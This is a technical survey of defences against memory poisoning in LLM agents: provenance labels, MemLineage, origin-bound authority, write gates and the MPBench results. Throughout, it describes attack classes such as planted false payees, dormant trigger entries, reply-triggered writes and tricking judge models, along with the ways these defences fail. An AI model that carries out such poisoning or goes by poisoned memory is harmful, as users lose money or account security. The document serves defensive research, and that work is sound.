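Suppose the office assistant's software gives the employee's own words a trust level of 3, output from a verified company tool 2, the agent's own notes 1, and untrusted sources 0. The assistant writes a trip summary from the employee's message, the company calendar and a hotel's web page. The summary takes the lowest trust level among its sources, min(3, 2, 0) = 0, so it counts as untrusted. Averaging the levels would give 1.67 and place the page's claims above the agent's own notes merely because they shared a summary with more trusted sources. Without the hotel page, the summary would get min(3, 2) = 2.

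Even that label may be too high. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Biba's model, explains that integrity differs from secrecy because a program can introduce bad information without reading any, but can't leak a secret it has never read. Language models introduce bad information when they misstate a document, so a summary of trusted sources can still be false. A designer can allow for this by counting the model as an input, which would give the second summary min(3, 2, 1) = 1.

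### When everything becomes untrusted

The rule can only lower trust, and repeated summarising makes the effect worse. Suppose one stored entry in ten came from an untrusted source, and each summary draws on ten entries at random. The chance that a summary has no untrusted input is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the assistant then summarises those summaries ten at a time, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Nearly everything in memory would carry the same label, so the software could no longer use it to make decisions. An old secrecy rule had the same problem in reverse, since it made a dictionary secret when someone used it to look up a word for a secret report.

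Labelling each claim separately reduces the loss. If a summary includes the employee's preference for aisle seats and a hotel's 11:00 checkout time, only the checkout time has to carry the web label. The software then needs a reliable way to match claims to sources. If the model did the matching, a hostile page could influence the label.

Separate summaries avoid some of that matching. The software can call the summariser once with only the employee's typed messages and again for each outside source, so the first call never includes the web page. This takes more model calls and loses connections between sources. For example, if she typed "yes, do that" after reading the assistant's description of a page, her words mean little without the description. But the assistant's replies can't simply be added to her messages, because they may repeat what the page said.

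Sometimes an item's trust level has to be raised as well. This is called endorsement, and a trusted party does it, for example when the employee confirms that a hotel's new address is correct. According to research on information flow, endorsement is safe only if the endorser is trusted about the data, and untrusted data can never serve as its own endorsement. The words "confirmed by the finance department" on a web page therefore don't raise the page's trust level. An endorsement should also apply only to what was confirmed. If the employee confirms one sentence, her endorsement doesn't extend to the rest of the summary or to every later use of that sentence.

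### MemLineage: recording an entry's ancestors

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps the source label by recording which earlier entries influenced each new one. The design assumes an attacker who knows how the whole system works and can write web pages, documents or tool output that the agent reads, but can't steal signing keys or alter the software that runs the agent. Each writer signs its entries, and a tamper-evident log records them. The signature proves who wrote an entry, but it doesn't help when the agent itself has written a misleading summary.

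The software therefore also keeps a graph of ancestry. Each link from a parent entry *p* to a new entry *c* has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much *p* influenced *c*. Links above a threshold τ pass on the parent's label. Ouyang and Hou number the levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so their version of the low-water-mark rule takes a maximum:

trust(c) = max over parents p of [1 if w(p, c) > τ, otherwise 0] × trust(p)

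They prove that if a chain starts with an untrusted entry and every link is above the threshold, the entry at the end is untrusted too, so the protection depends on the weights. In one of their tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later weight is 30% smaller, so the fifth is about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would lose the label at that link. They advise a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five.

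Ouyang and Hou's simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent retrieved or received from a tool before writing. It misses little but labels too much as untrusted. Another method has a second model judge how much each parent influenced the new entry. If no link passes the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted by default. They acknowledge that an attacker can defeat this rule by getting the judge to score every parent low. To make that harder, they present the parents' text to the judge as quoted data and limit its length. Operators can also change the default to untrusted, but this causes more false alarms.

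Before a sensitive action, a gate checks the labels of the memories that supplied the action's details. It can allow the action, deny it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again. It can also repair the action. For example, if the recipient of a payment came from an outside note and a trusted bill names a different one, the gate can substitute the recipient from the bill.

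In tests with scripted attacks and no live model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack that Ouyang and Hou tried, while signatures alone stopped one. They also ran six AgentDojo banking cases with a live model. An ordinary attack succeeded in only one case against the undefended agent, so they made the setup deliberately vulnerable. The attack then succeeded in all six cases both without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but six cases are weak evidence of how it would perform in everyday use.

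### Authority bound to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that memory systems should not rely on ancestry links, because an attacker can influence them. When the software stores an entry, Louck's design, TMA-NM, fixes what that entry may be used for. Content from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, the agent's own notes may only inform an answer, and untrusted content may not support any action with outside consequences. Anything derived from untrusted content inherits the same restriction, even if its new wording seems harmless.

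The attacker in this design controls outside content but can't forge an entry's origin, break cryptography or use the channel through which the user approves actions. Louck describes three ways to make such content look more trustworthy. The agent can summarise it, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several copies that appear to confirm one another.

Before an action such as a payment, the software takes the detail that matters for security, such as the recipient, and checks whether an untrusted entry is behind it:

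1. If no untrusted entry supports the value, the action can proceed.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, the action can proceed.
3. If the user has just authorised this exact action, it can proceed once.
4. Otherwise, the software blocks it.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and share no upstream data. The user's authorisation covers a single use of a particular tool, value and amount, so nobody can change the recipient after the user approves the payment.

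Louck described the design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a model checker to try every sequence of events in a small version. With three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources, the checker found no violation in 3,270 reachable states. It did find violations when the gate relied on content or on ancestry links that rewriting could change, and when the software did not permanently set an entry's origin when writing it. A further check showed that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck extends that result to any number of entries and sessions with a hand-written argument, and leaves the full machine-checked proof to future work.

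The experiments used eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker's action went ahead, first with the poisoned entry unchanged and then averaged over the three ways of disguising its origin.

| Basis for allowing the action | Unchanged entry | Disguised origin |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Score for how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
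| Ancestry links | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking within the current session only | 84% | 68% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

The design's 0% attack success rate comes from 192 runs for each kind of attack, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. The design also allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. Newer models might attempt fewer of the attacker's actions, but the gate's decision doesn't depend on the model. In a separate test on Mem0, which rewrites entries when storing them, attacks succeeded in 50% of undefended runs and none of the 96 protected ones. The labels survived because the software kept them in its own record instead of reading them back from the rewritten text.

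Louck criticises MemLineage mainly for its default. If an attacker suppresses the judge's scores, the link disappears and the entry counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this weakness and offer a stricter default. Louck tested a comparable version on three models. It cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. It also blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was inconclusive.

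These figures don't measure MemLineage itself, because Louck tested a similar rule within the benchmark's own software and treated summarising as breaking the link. MemLineage's simplest method would link the summary to every page the agent had just read, and rewording alone wouldn't remove that link. The criticism is stronger for trusted tools, because their output can look trustworthy even when it only repeats what an outsider wrote.

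Louck's design also requires the software to record which sources the agent used, so that a new note based on a web page gets the web label. In the formal model, rewriting changes an entry's text and links but not its origin. The proof shows that the gate is safe if labels survive rewriting, but not whether an ordinary agent's software can preserve them.

### Matching authority to the risk of an action

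Xu and colleagues call their design the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. Its attacker controls what the agent reads in one task and tries to cause an unauthorised action in a later one, but can't change the platform's records. The firewall applies the low-water-mark rule to each claim instead of the whole entry:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each source that supports the claim)

The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Only a recorded event, such as a click on a confirmation button, can raise a claim above this limit. The event must match the user, the target, the kind of action and the permitted scope. The firewall then compares the claim's authority with the risk of the action.

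| Kind of action | Example | Lowest authority allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching or inspecting a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Outside effect | Sending an email or deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Booking or paying | User-confirmed |
| Credential change | Updating a password | User-confirmed |

The software finds the supporting memories by first looking for memory identifiers in the proposed action. If there are none, it matches details such as account names and web addresses against its records. When several memories match, it keeps them all and uses the lowest authority among them. This prevents an unrelated confirmation from authorising a dangerous action, although an unclear match can block a legitimate one.

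One test used 30 malicious and 12 legitimate synthetic cases, with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went ahead in 93% of the malicious cases. The firewall blocked it in every malicious case and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. In a larger test on scenarios from 726 recorded AgentDojo runs, a content filter let 52% of the attacks through and blocked 23% of the legitimate actions, while no attacks succeeded against the firewall.

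Written warnings did not replace the gate. In one test, Xu and colleagues removed the gate and had the model describe each entry's source in the memory text. Attacks on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 87% when the model wrote ordinary summaries. This agrees with Laddha and colleagues' finding that models don't reliably rank labelled instructions.

The perfect scores need careful interpretation because the legitimate high-risk cases already had a recorded confirmation and the malicious ones did not, which is the difference the firewall checks. The tests show that the software applies its rule correctly, even after rewording, but they don't measure how often real users would face a confirmation request or whether they would read it. The firewall may also miss harm that builds up through several low-risk actions.

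Memory search also affects how often the firewall blocks legitimate actions. When the researchers added 20 irrelevant memories to the AgentDojo cases and retrieved only ten entries, legitimate actions succeeded 79% of the time, because the search often missed the confirmed entry. Retrieving 20 entries raised the success rate to 99%. No attack succeeded at either setting.

### Limiting how much a source can change a belief

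A check before an action does nothing about a false answer. Louck says plainly that untrusted memories can still influence what the agent tells the user, and recommends showing their source. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, addresses the belief itself. His memory system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with each new observation. The weight of an observation is its reliability *r*:

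r = min(source score, content score)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The content score depends on how confident the wording is, which an attacker can easily control. In Singh's test, false claims scored 0.96 on average when written in an authoritative style and 0.25 when hedged. Reliability is the lower of the two scores, so an authoritative false claim from a web channel with a source score of 0.2 still gets min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2.

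The simulated attacker sent up to 50 false observations against a belief that rested on four trusted ones. With the source limit, none of the 400 trials at each number of false observations overturned the belief. A system that kept the latest value failed every time after a single false observation, and one that followed the majority failed once there were ten. The limit worked for channels with a source score of 0.5 or less and failed above about 0.55.

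The boundary follows from the update formula, in which an observation with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*) when there are two competing values. At 0.2, that factor is 0.25, so repeating a false claim makes it less likely. At 0.6, the factor is 1.5, so each repetition raises the claim's odds by half. Starting from even odds, four trusted observations with a reliability of 0.9 produce odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, but 22 repetitions of a false claim at 0.6 overturn them. Adding a third possible value lowers the break-even point from 0.5 to one third, so 0.5 is not a general safety limit.

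The same arithmetic also reduces accuracy when a low-scoring source is right. When the true correction came from a channel with a score of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the case with the most conflicting information. If a hotel has moved, its own website could make the assistant less likely to accept the new address.

This design also fails when the source label is lost. When the false claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's score, the attack succeeded every time. It failed again when the simulation carried the original low score through the tool. Singh did not build the tracking that a working agent would need to do this, and the experiments assign each source the correct score in advance. They show what a source limit can do once the label has survived, while the other designs try to make sure it survives.

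### What the guarantees assume about the surrounding software

All four designs need the software to label text correctly when it arrives, and Louck states this as a condition of the proofs. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, false output from that channel still arrives with a genuine label.

The software also has to carry labels through every tool, because a genuine company search tool can still return a stranger's document. Louck, like Xu and colleagues, gives a tool's output the lowest trust level among the tool's inputs. This requires the software to record what went into the tool, including data the tool fetched itself. Louck makes an exception for approved tools whose own records are authoritative, provided that all their inputs are trusted.

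Every action with consequences must pass through the gate. The Purdue University slides list complete coverage as a required property of a reference monitor, the component that enforces access rules. Checking the office assistant's payment tool protects little if the assistant can also pay through an unchecked command line.

Software can also fail to identify the memory behind an action. The recipient of a payment is a separate field in the tool call, so the software can compare it with stored entries. But if the model assembles an account number from fragments in several notes, a simple comparison may not find those fragments. One of Louck's supporting experiments relied on this kind of text matching. Louck suggests attaching a label to each value and carrying it through every step, but leaves that to future work.

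Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the trusted records are incomplete or wrong. The software treats missing source information as untrusted, so when 20% of records lacked it, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. False information was more harmful because it let some attacks succeed. Forging 10% of the confirmations allowed 8.8% of attacks through, and marking 10% of actions as less risky than they were allowed 11.2%. None of these designs protects a user whom an attacker persuades to press the real confirmation button.

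Louck also tested the requirement for two independent sources against an attacker who controlled some of them. The attack failed when the attacker controlled one source, but succeeded 67% of the time when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Controlling two sources in the same domain worked equally well if the software counted them separately, and failed if it counted them as one. A travel agency and a booking site that copies its data should therefore count as a single source.

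### The entry about two-factor login

The stored line is "The user agreed to skip two-factor login," which looks innocent. The check before an action uses the source label that the software attached when it saved the summary, so it doesn't depend on the wording.

If the software labels whole summaries, it marks the line as untrusted because the help page was among the inputs. If it labels each claim, it looks for the source of this particular line. A typed message from the employee saying that she wants to skip the check would support it. If the only match is the help page, or the software can't tell where the line came from, the line gets the page's external level.

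Suppose the assistant now tries to turn off two-factor login on her travel account. This belongs with credential changes, for which the policy of Xu and colleagues requires a recorded confirmation. External content is far below that level, and a message she typed would count as user history, which is also too low, so the firewall would ask for confirmation in either case. Louck's rule would block the change if the line came from the web but allow it if she wrote the line herself. For a change that weakens an account's security, the stricter policy of Xu and colleagues is better, because asking takes a few seconds and a wrong guess about the line's origin could expose the account.

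In its request, the assistant should name the account and the change, and tell her that the note came from a summary that included a web page. If she refuses, the assistant leaves two-factor login on and stops treating the note as her preference. If she agrees, the software records her approval for only that change to that account. The note keeps its web label, and her approval doesn't override her employer's login rules.

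An omitted step is harder to catch than a changed setting. While writing a login procedure for the booking portal, the assistant might leave out the second check because its memory lists that as the employee's preference. A gate that looks only for risky actions could miss this, since an omission doesn't produce a tool call. The designers can fix this by having the login tool require the second check by default and treating any request to omit it as a credential change. The assistant then has to request the omission explicitly, and the software can refuse until the employee confirms.

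## Deciding which writes to accept, reject or hold

When an agent decides to remember something, a write gate checks the entry before it is stored and can accept, reject or hold it. A check before an action can stop a bad payment, but the false entry behind the payment stays in memory and can still mislead the user when the assistant answers a question. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that filtering the current prompt can't undo a write that has already happened.

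*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes three kinds of check for this stage: scanning the content, verifying its source, and scoring how unusual it looks. The decision should also depend on what the entry could change, because a mistake about a checkout time does much less harm than a mistake about a bank account.

### Writes that change later behaviour

A write changes later behaviour if, for at least one future request, the agent would act differently with the entry than without it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, turn a similar comparison into a measurement. They give a model a request *q* with all the retrieved memories *M*, repeat the request with one memory *mᵢ* removed, and take the distance *d* between the two responses:

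influence(mᵢ) = d(response(q, M), response(q, M without mᵢ))

This works only after retrieval and for one request at a time. A gate runs before anyone knows what the user will ask, and some entries that Gao and colleagues tested had little influence until a particular task came up. Designers therefore need a substitute they can check when an entry is written, and the entry's type is a reasonable one.

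| Type of entry | Example | What a false version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fact | The hotel's checkout time is 11:00 | Spoil one plan |
| Preference | The user likes aisle seats | Repeat an unwanted choice until she notices |
| Contact or payee | The Lisbon office takes deposits at a certain account | Send messages or money to a stranger |
| Procedure | Expense reports go through a certain upload site | Repeat a harmful step whenever the task comes up |
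| Permission | Bookings under €2,000 need no approval | Remove the check that would have caught other errors |

The order runs roughly from least to most harmful, though a false payee, for example, can do more harm than a false procedure for naming files.

Whether an entry is phrased as a command or a statement is a poor guide to its effect. "Always write times on the 24-hour clock" is a command, but it would only annoy the user if it were wrong. A statement such as "The Lisbon office takes deposits at the account ending 4471" could redirect every deposit the assistant pays. The simplest attacks tested by Gao and colleagues include statements like this, such as a note that a company's software service has moved to a new address.

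It is more useful to classify a memory entry by where its value could end up than by how it is worded. An entry is a contact or payee if the assistant can copy its value into the recipient, account or address field of a tool, and designers can list those fields in advance. For example, a hotel's phone number is a contact if the assistant can place calls, but a passing fact if the assistant only displays it.

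### The gate as an algorithm

The gate takes the content, its source label, the type of entry, the scope (whom and what the entry would apply to) and the existing memory, which it searches for conflicts. It applies its rules in order and stops at the first outcome:

```
function gate(content, source, type, scope, memory):
    if source is missing:
        source = untrusted
    if content contains a secret:
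        return REJECT
    if type is permission:
        return REJECT
    if content does not fit the form for its type:
        return REJECT
    if scope is wider than the source may set:
        return REJECT

    if type is passing fact:
        if content conflicts with memory:
            return QUARANTINE
        return ACCEPT      # untrusted facts go to a separate store
    if source is not the user:
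        return QUARANTINE
    if type is preference:
        return ACCEPT      # replaces her earlier choice
    if type is contact, payee or procedure:
        return ASK
    return REJECT
```

The aisle seat preference is the easy case. The employee typed it herself, it applies only to her own travel, and she is entitled to choose her seat, so the gate accepts it without asking for confirmation. If she later types that she prefers the window, the gate replaces the old entry, because people are allowed to change their own preferences.

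The gate quarantines the web page's claim about the official travel provider, putting it in a holding area for candidate entries that the agent cannot yet use. It does this because the entry came from a web page and counts as a contact, since the assistant could copy the firm's name into a booking. The gate won't store the line about two-factor login as a memory because the line would act as a permission, whoever wrote it. It also rejects the spending limit, which the employer should set somewhere the assistant can't rewrite.

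The secret check has to come before any rule that could hold an entry, because quarantine also stores entries. Otherwise, the employee's API key would sit in the holding area in plain text. The scope check stops her from setting a company-wide preference from her own chat.

The last line rejects by default, so an entry stays out of memory unless a rule admits it. A designer who adds a new type of entry and forgets to write a rule for it will get complaints about missing memories. If the default were to accept, the same mistake would let in every entry of that type, and probably nobody would notice.

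### Typed entries and promotion

This kind of gate depends on each entry having the right type. If the model that wrote an entry also chose its type, a hostile page could cause it to label a payee as a passing fact. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes a defence that leaves this decision to the software around the agent. That software keeps a registry of schemas, which are fixed forms that list the fields an entry may have, and decides whether an entry fits one.

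Their design has a candidate store and a trusted store. Automatic summaries, the agent's notes, tool output and outside content can enter only the candidate store, which the software never loads into the agent's context automatically. Promotion moves a candidate *c* into trusted memory, and it happens if and only if all five conditions hold:

Schema(c) and SourceAllowed(c) and ScopeAllowed(c) and Auth(c) ≤ A_max and TTL(c) ≤ T_max

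*Auth* is the entry's authority and *TTL* is how long it will last. The software sets their limits, *A_max* and *T_max*. For example, a schema could have a seat field that accepts only "aisle", "window" or "no preference". A candidate that fills in this field for one user, influences only seat selection and expires after a year could pass all five conditions if the policy allows its source.

According to Zha and Wang, several kinds of content fail the schema condition:

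- free-form instructions for the future
- tool permissions and policy updates
- rules that apply to other users
- executable commands
- rules about communicating with outsiders

The model may propose a candidate but can't approve it. When the software loads trusted memory, it shows the model a fixed rendering of the approved fields, so the candidate's original text never enters the context automatically. Adding a free-text "notes" field to the schema would undo much of this protection, because the field could hold any kind of sentence.

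The five conditions limit the damage a false entry can cause, but they don't test whether an entry is true. Software can judge potential damage much more reliably than truth. A false seat preference from an allowed source would pass, although it could do little harm.

Zha and Wang applied their full defence, which includes three other mechanisms, to one of the three agent frameworks they studied. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and that legitimate work continued, but they give no counts for either. They also accept that typed memory can express less than free text. *MemLineage* describes this approach as important but intentionally coarse. In that paper's simulation, its own design matched the security of coarse gating and lost less harmless recall. This result is only suggestive because the simulation approximated the competing design.

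A gate that is too strict can also keep correct facts out of memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tests a gate designed to keep out a model's invented facts by checking them for self-consistency. On conversation data, the gate reduced contamination by 20% to 62%, depending on the model. But in one of the benchmarks it also rejected 42% of the correct facts that the researchers used as probes, which a working system would have lost permanently.

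Quarantine makes such mistakes recoverable. If an email gives a hotel's new address, the software can hold the entry and promote it to memory once the company directory shows the same address. Held entries can be promoted by a fixed rule like this one or approved by a person. An entry that is not promoted should eventually expire, or the holding area will grow into a second memory full of unverified claims.

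### Scoring the risk of an entry

Faizan proposes a gate that adds up warning signs. His risk engine sits between the extraction of a memory and its storage, and considers five signals:

| Signal | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|
| Reputation of the source | Low, medium or high risk, with no points given |
| Wording that asks for lasting influence, such as "from now on" | +30 |
| A domain, contact or vendor new to the organisation | +30 |
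| Contradiction of an existing memory | +40, and the engine holds the entry for the user to confirm |
| A sensitive category, such as banking details or vendors | +20, whatever the source |

A page that asks the assistant to remember an unfamiliar travel provider, when memory already names another, would score 30 + 30 + 40 + 20 = 120 before any points for its source. The sample record in Faizan's post gives a similar claim 70 and classes it as high risk. Faizan says high-scoring entries may be rejected, quarantined, flagged for confirmation or marked as untrusted, but sets no thresholds for choosing among these outcomes. The points are best read as a sketch of how a designer might weigh the signals.

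The short program that accompanies the post shows how scores based on wording can go wrong. In its simpler scheme, an unconfirmed memory starts with 25 points, each of four text patterns it matches adds 25, and 50 points make it risky. One pattern looks for words such as "support", "contact" and "booking", so an unconfirmed note that "the booking includes breakfast" would score 50 and count as risky. The sentence about deposits to the account ending 4471 matches none of the patterns, so it would score 25 and pass. The five-signal version would do better because it adds points for payment instructions and unfamiliar payees.

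The program also scores memories when the agent retrieves them, not when it stores them, so it illustrates a filter on reading rather than the gate on writing that the post describes.

Contradiction is probably the most useful of the five signals for the office assistant, but it depends on what is already in memory. If the employer's real travel provider isn't stored, a false claim about it conflicts with nothing. If the false claim is stored first, the true one will look like the contradiction. A conflict is a good reason to hold a new entry, but it doesn't show whether the new entry or the stored one is wrong.

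TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats an entry that gets through. This is a fair objection to relying on the gate alone, and it is the reason to keep the source label and the check before an action even after the gate accepts an entry. Faizan reports no measurements, so the scheme's error rates are unknown.

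### Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard, an open-source OWASP incubator project, checks every read and write to an agent's memory. It is OWASP's reference implementation for the memory-poisoning entry in its list of agent risks. Its detectors look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets or personal data, changes to protected settings, unusual sizes and rapid repeated changes. A policy file links each kind of finding to one of four actions: allow, redact, quarantine or block. Redaction suits an otherwise useful note that contains a password, since the software can store the rest.

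The example policy on the project's page blocks apparent injections and changes to protected settings, redacts secrets, and quarantines only entries of unusual size. Its default action is "allow", so an entry that sets off no detector goes straight into memory. The sentence about deposits would probably be accepted if the assistant wrote it to an ordinary key, because it contains no command or secret. An operator who wants to hold or reject such entries would need to write a stricter policy.

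Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports results from the project's own benchmark of 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. The guard caught 37 of the attacks and raised no false alarms, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. It caught every prompt injection and every attempt to change a protected setting. Two of the three missed attacks were access keys slightly longer than the length the detector checks for, and the third was a large block of data just below the size limit.

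These results show that the detectors are fast and mostly recognise the patterns their designers had in mind. They raised no false alarms, but with only 15 harmless samples, the actual rate could still be as high as about 20%. The four attack categories also leave out plausible false facts, which are the hardest case for a write gate. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, calls the current detectors a first layer and expects users who face greater threats to add others.

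### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure how often attacks get into an agent's memory and how often they later affect the agent. It contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The researchers ran OpenClaw and HERMES with their default prompts and memory settings, using GPT-OSS-120B for both.

Each attack case gives the agent an ordinary task involving outside material that contains hostile text. After the session, a second model inspects the memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which it finds one:

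ASR = cases with the attacker's instruction in memory / all attack cases

In a new session, the agent then gets a related request. The retrieval success rate (RSR) covers only the cases in which the write succeeded, and measures how often the agent's response follows the stored instruction:

RSR = cases in which the response follows the instruction / cases with the instruction in memory

The attacks fall into six classes. Two contain commands to save something, and one of these takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". A third repeats a claim so that it survives compaction. A fourth presents a false fact as ordinary knowledge, a fifth invents a record of a past success, and the sixth gets a harmful step into a skill. The skill attack has 240 cases, and each of the others has 600.

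| Attack class | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | HERMES ASR | HERMES RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for a reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
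| Harmful step in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class gives the share of attacks that both entered memory and influenced a later session. This share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES across the classes. The agents differ much more on this combined share than on either rate alone.

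On OpenClaw, the command that waited for the user's reply got into memory more than three times as often as the direct command. The user's "yes" triggered the write, but the content came from the document. A gate therefore has to label the entry by the source of its content. If it used whoever triggered the write, it would treat the entry as the user's own.

Dash and colleagues conclude that attacks with overt signals worked better on OpenClaw than attacks without them. This holds on average, but the invented record of success, which contains no command, entered memory more often than the direct command did.

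### Why HERMES was easier to poison

Dash and colleagues attribute the higher attack success rate on HERMES to its more permissive rule for saving text and its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, which hostile text can easily reach. The permissive rule matters most for attacks without overt commands, because these succeed only if the agent itself chooses to save the text. Plausible false facts entered memory in 64.50% of cases on HERMES and 8.33% on OpenClaw.

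The difference in RSR comes mainly from how the two agents load memory. HERMES puts it into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. The write gate is especially important for designs like HERMES because no retrieval step can filter out an accepted entry later. After Cisco's MemoryTrap report, Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, which OWASP's co-lead for memory poisoning called the right fix for that route.

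These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because the agents differ in several ways at once. Dash and colleagues didn't test the settings individually, such as by running HERMES with only its compaction threshold raised.

The study has other limits. Another model might save or obey hostile text less often than GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the hostile text in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the cases from templates, so they may be more uniform than real attacks. Dash and colleagues report that the judging model agreed with human annotators on a random sample, but they don't give the rate of agreement. The results are better evidence of how the weaknesses of these two designs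 compare than of how often attacks would succeed in an office.

### What the detectors caught

Dash and colleagues also tested four prompt-injection defences on material from the benchmark. The table shows how many attacks each caught, how many harmless inputs it flagged, and how its results differed between attacks with and without overt signals.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Caught, overt signals | Caught, no overt signals |
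|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

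PromptArmor had the best overall balance, catching 67.67% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%, but it missed more than half of the attacks that contained no overt instructions. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than hostile ones.

Because adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning didn't help, Dash and colleagues suggest that the weakness is structural. Retraining PIGuard, however, raised its detection of attacks without overt signals from 18.34% to 46.66%, so a detector can learn something about them. Still, no version of any detector caught half of these attacks, and a false statement can have exactly the same wording as a true one.

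*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports worse results for general safety classifiers. Three of the four it tested let through all 70 poisoned entries at storage, and the fourth let through 85.7%. One of the three, AprielGuard, had been trained specifically on memory poisoning. The entries came from an experiment on evading filters, so the figures probably reflect difficult cases rather than typical attacks.

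### Base rates

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can cause trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant processes 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are hostile. That prevalence is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, because nobody has measured the real one. With PromptArmor's rates:

- Hostile inputs caught: 10 × 0.6767 ≈ 7
- Hostile inputs missed: 10 − 7 = 3
- Harmless inputs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

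About 107 inputs are flagged, and only about one flag in 16 is correct. If the software rejects every flagged input, it loses material from about 100 harmless inputs and still lets three hostile ones through. If it asks the user about each one, she will answer about 100 needless questions to stop seven attacks, and she may stop reading the questions carefully.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile inputs. With 100 hostile inputs in 10,000, PromptArmor would catch about 68 and flag 99 harmless ones, so about two flags in five would be correct. Detection also depends on the type of attack. If all ten hostile inputs in the first example avoided overt instructions, the detector would catch only about four.

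PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. Its percentages are consistent with a test on 300 hostile and 300 harmless inputs, in which case 1% represents three false alarms. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%, which would mean flagging 20 to 290 of the 10,000 harmless inputs in the example. At its original false-alarm rate of 45%, CommandSans would flag about 4,500.

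### Content scanning with source rules

Content checks also have difficulty detecting harm that lies outside the entry they are examining. Gao and colleagues tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest, a single entry is harmful by itself. In the second, an attacker splits the harm across several entries that look innocent separately. In the third, an attacker plants an entry that has no effect until a certain task comes up. The table shows how often the agent's response matched the attacker's goal.

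| Defence | Single entry | Split across entries | Dormant entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Giving reliable sources more weight in retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| Model that judges each write | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
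| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated the simplest attacks but did much less against the others. The combined defence, which uses source weighting, the filter for unusual entries and validation before storage, did best in every column. Gao and colleagues conclude that checking entries one at a time inherently misses some attacks, because the harm appears only when entries are combined or a trigger arrives.

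Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that a gate based on type would miss fewer attacks. In the split attack, three harmless-looking remarks lead an agent to use a hostile server, but one of them has to contain the server's address. The dormant entry tells the agent to copy a monthly report to an outside mailbox. The gate described above would class the address as a contact and the mailing rule as a procedure, and it would hold both if they came from an untrusted source. The researchers didn't test such a gate, so this is an inference from their examples.

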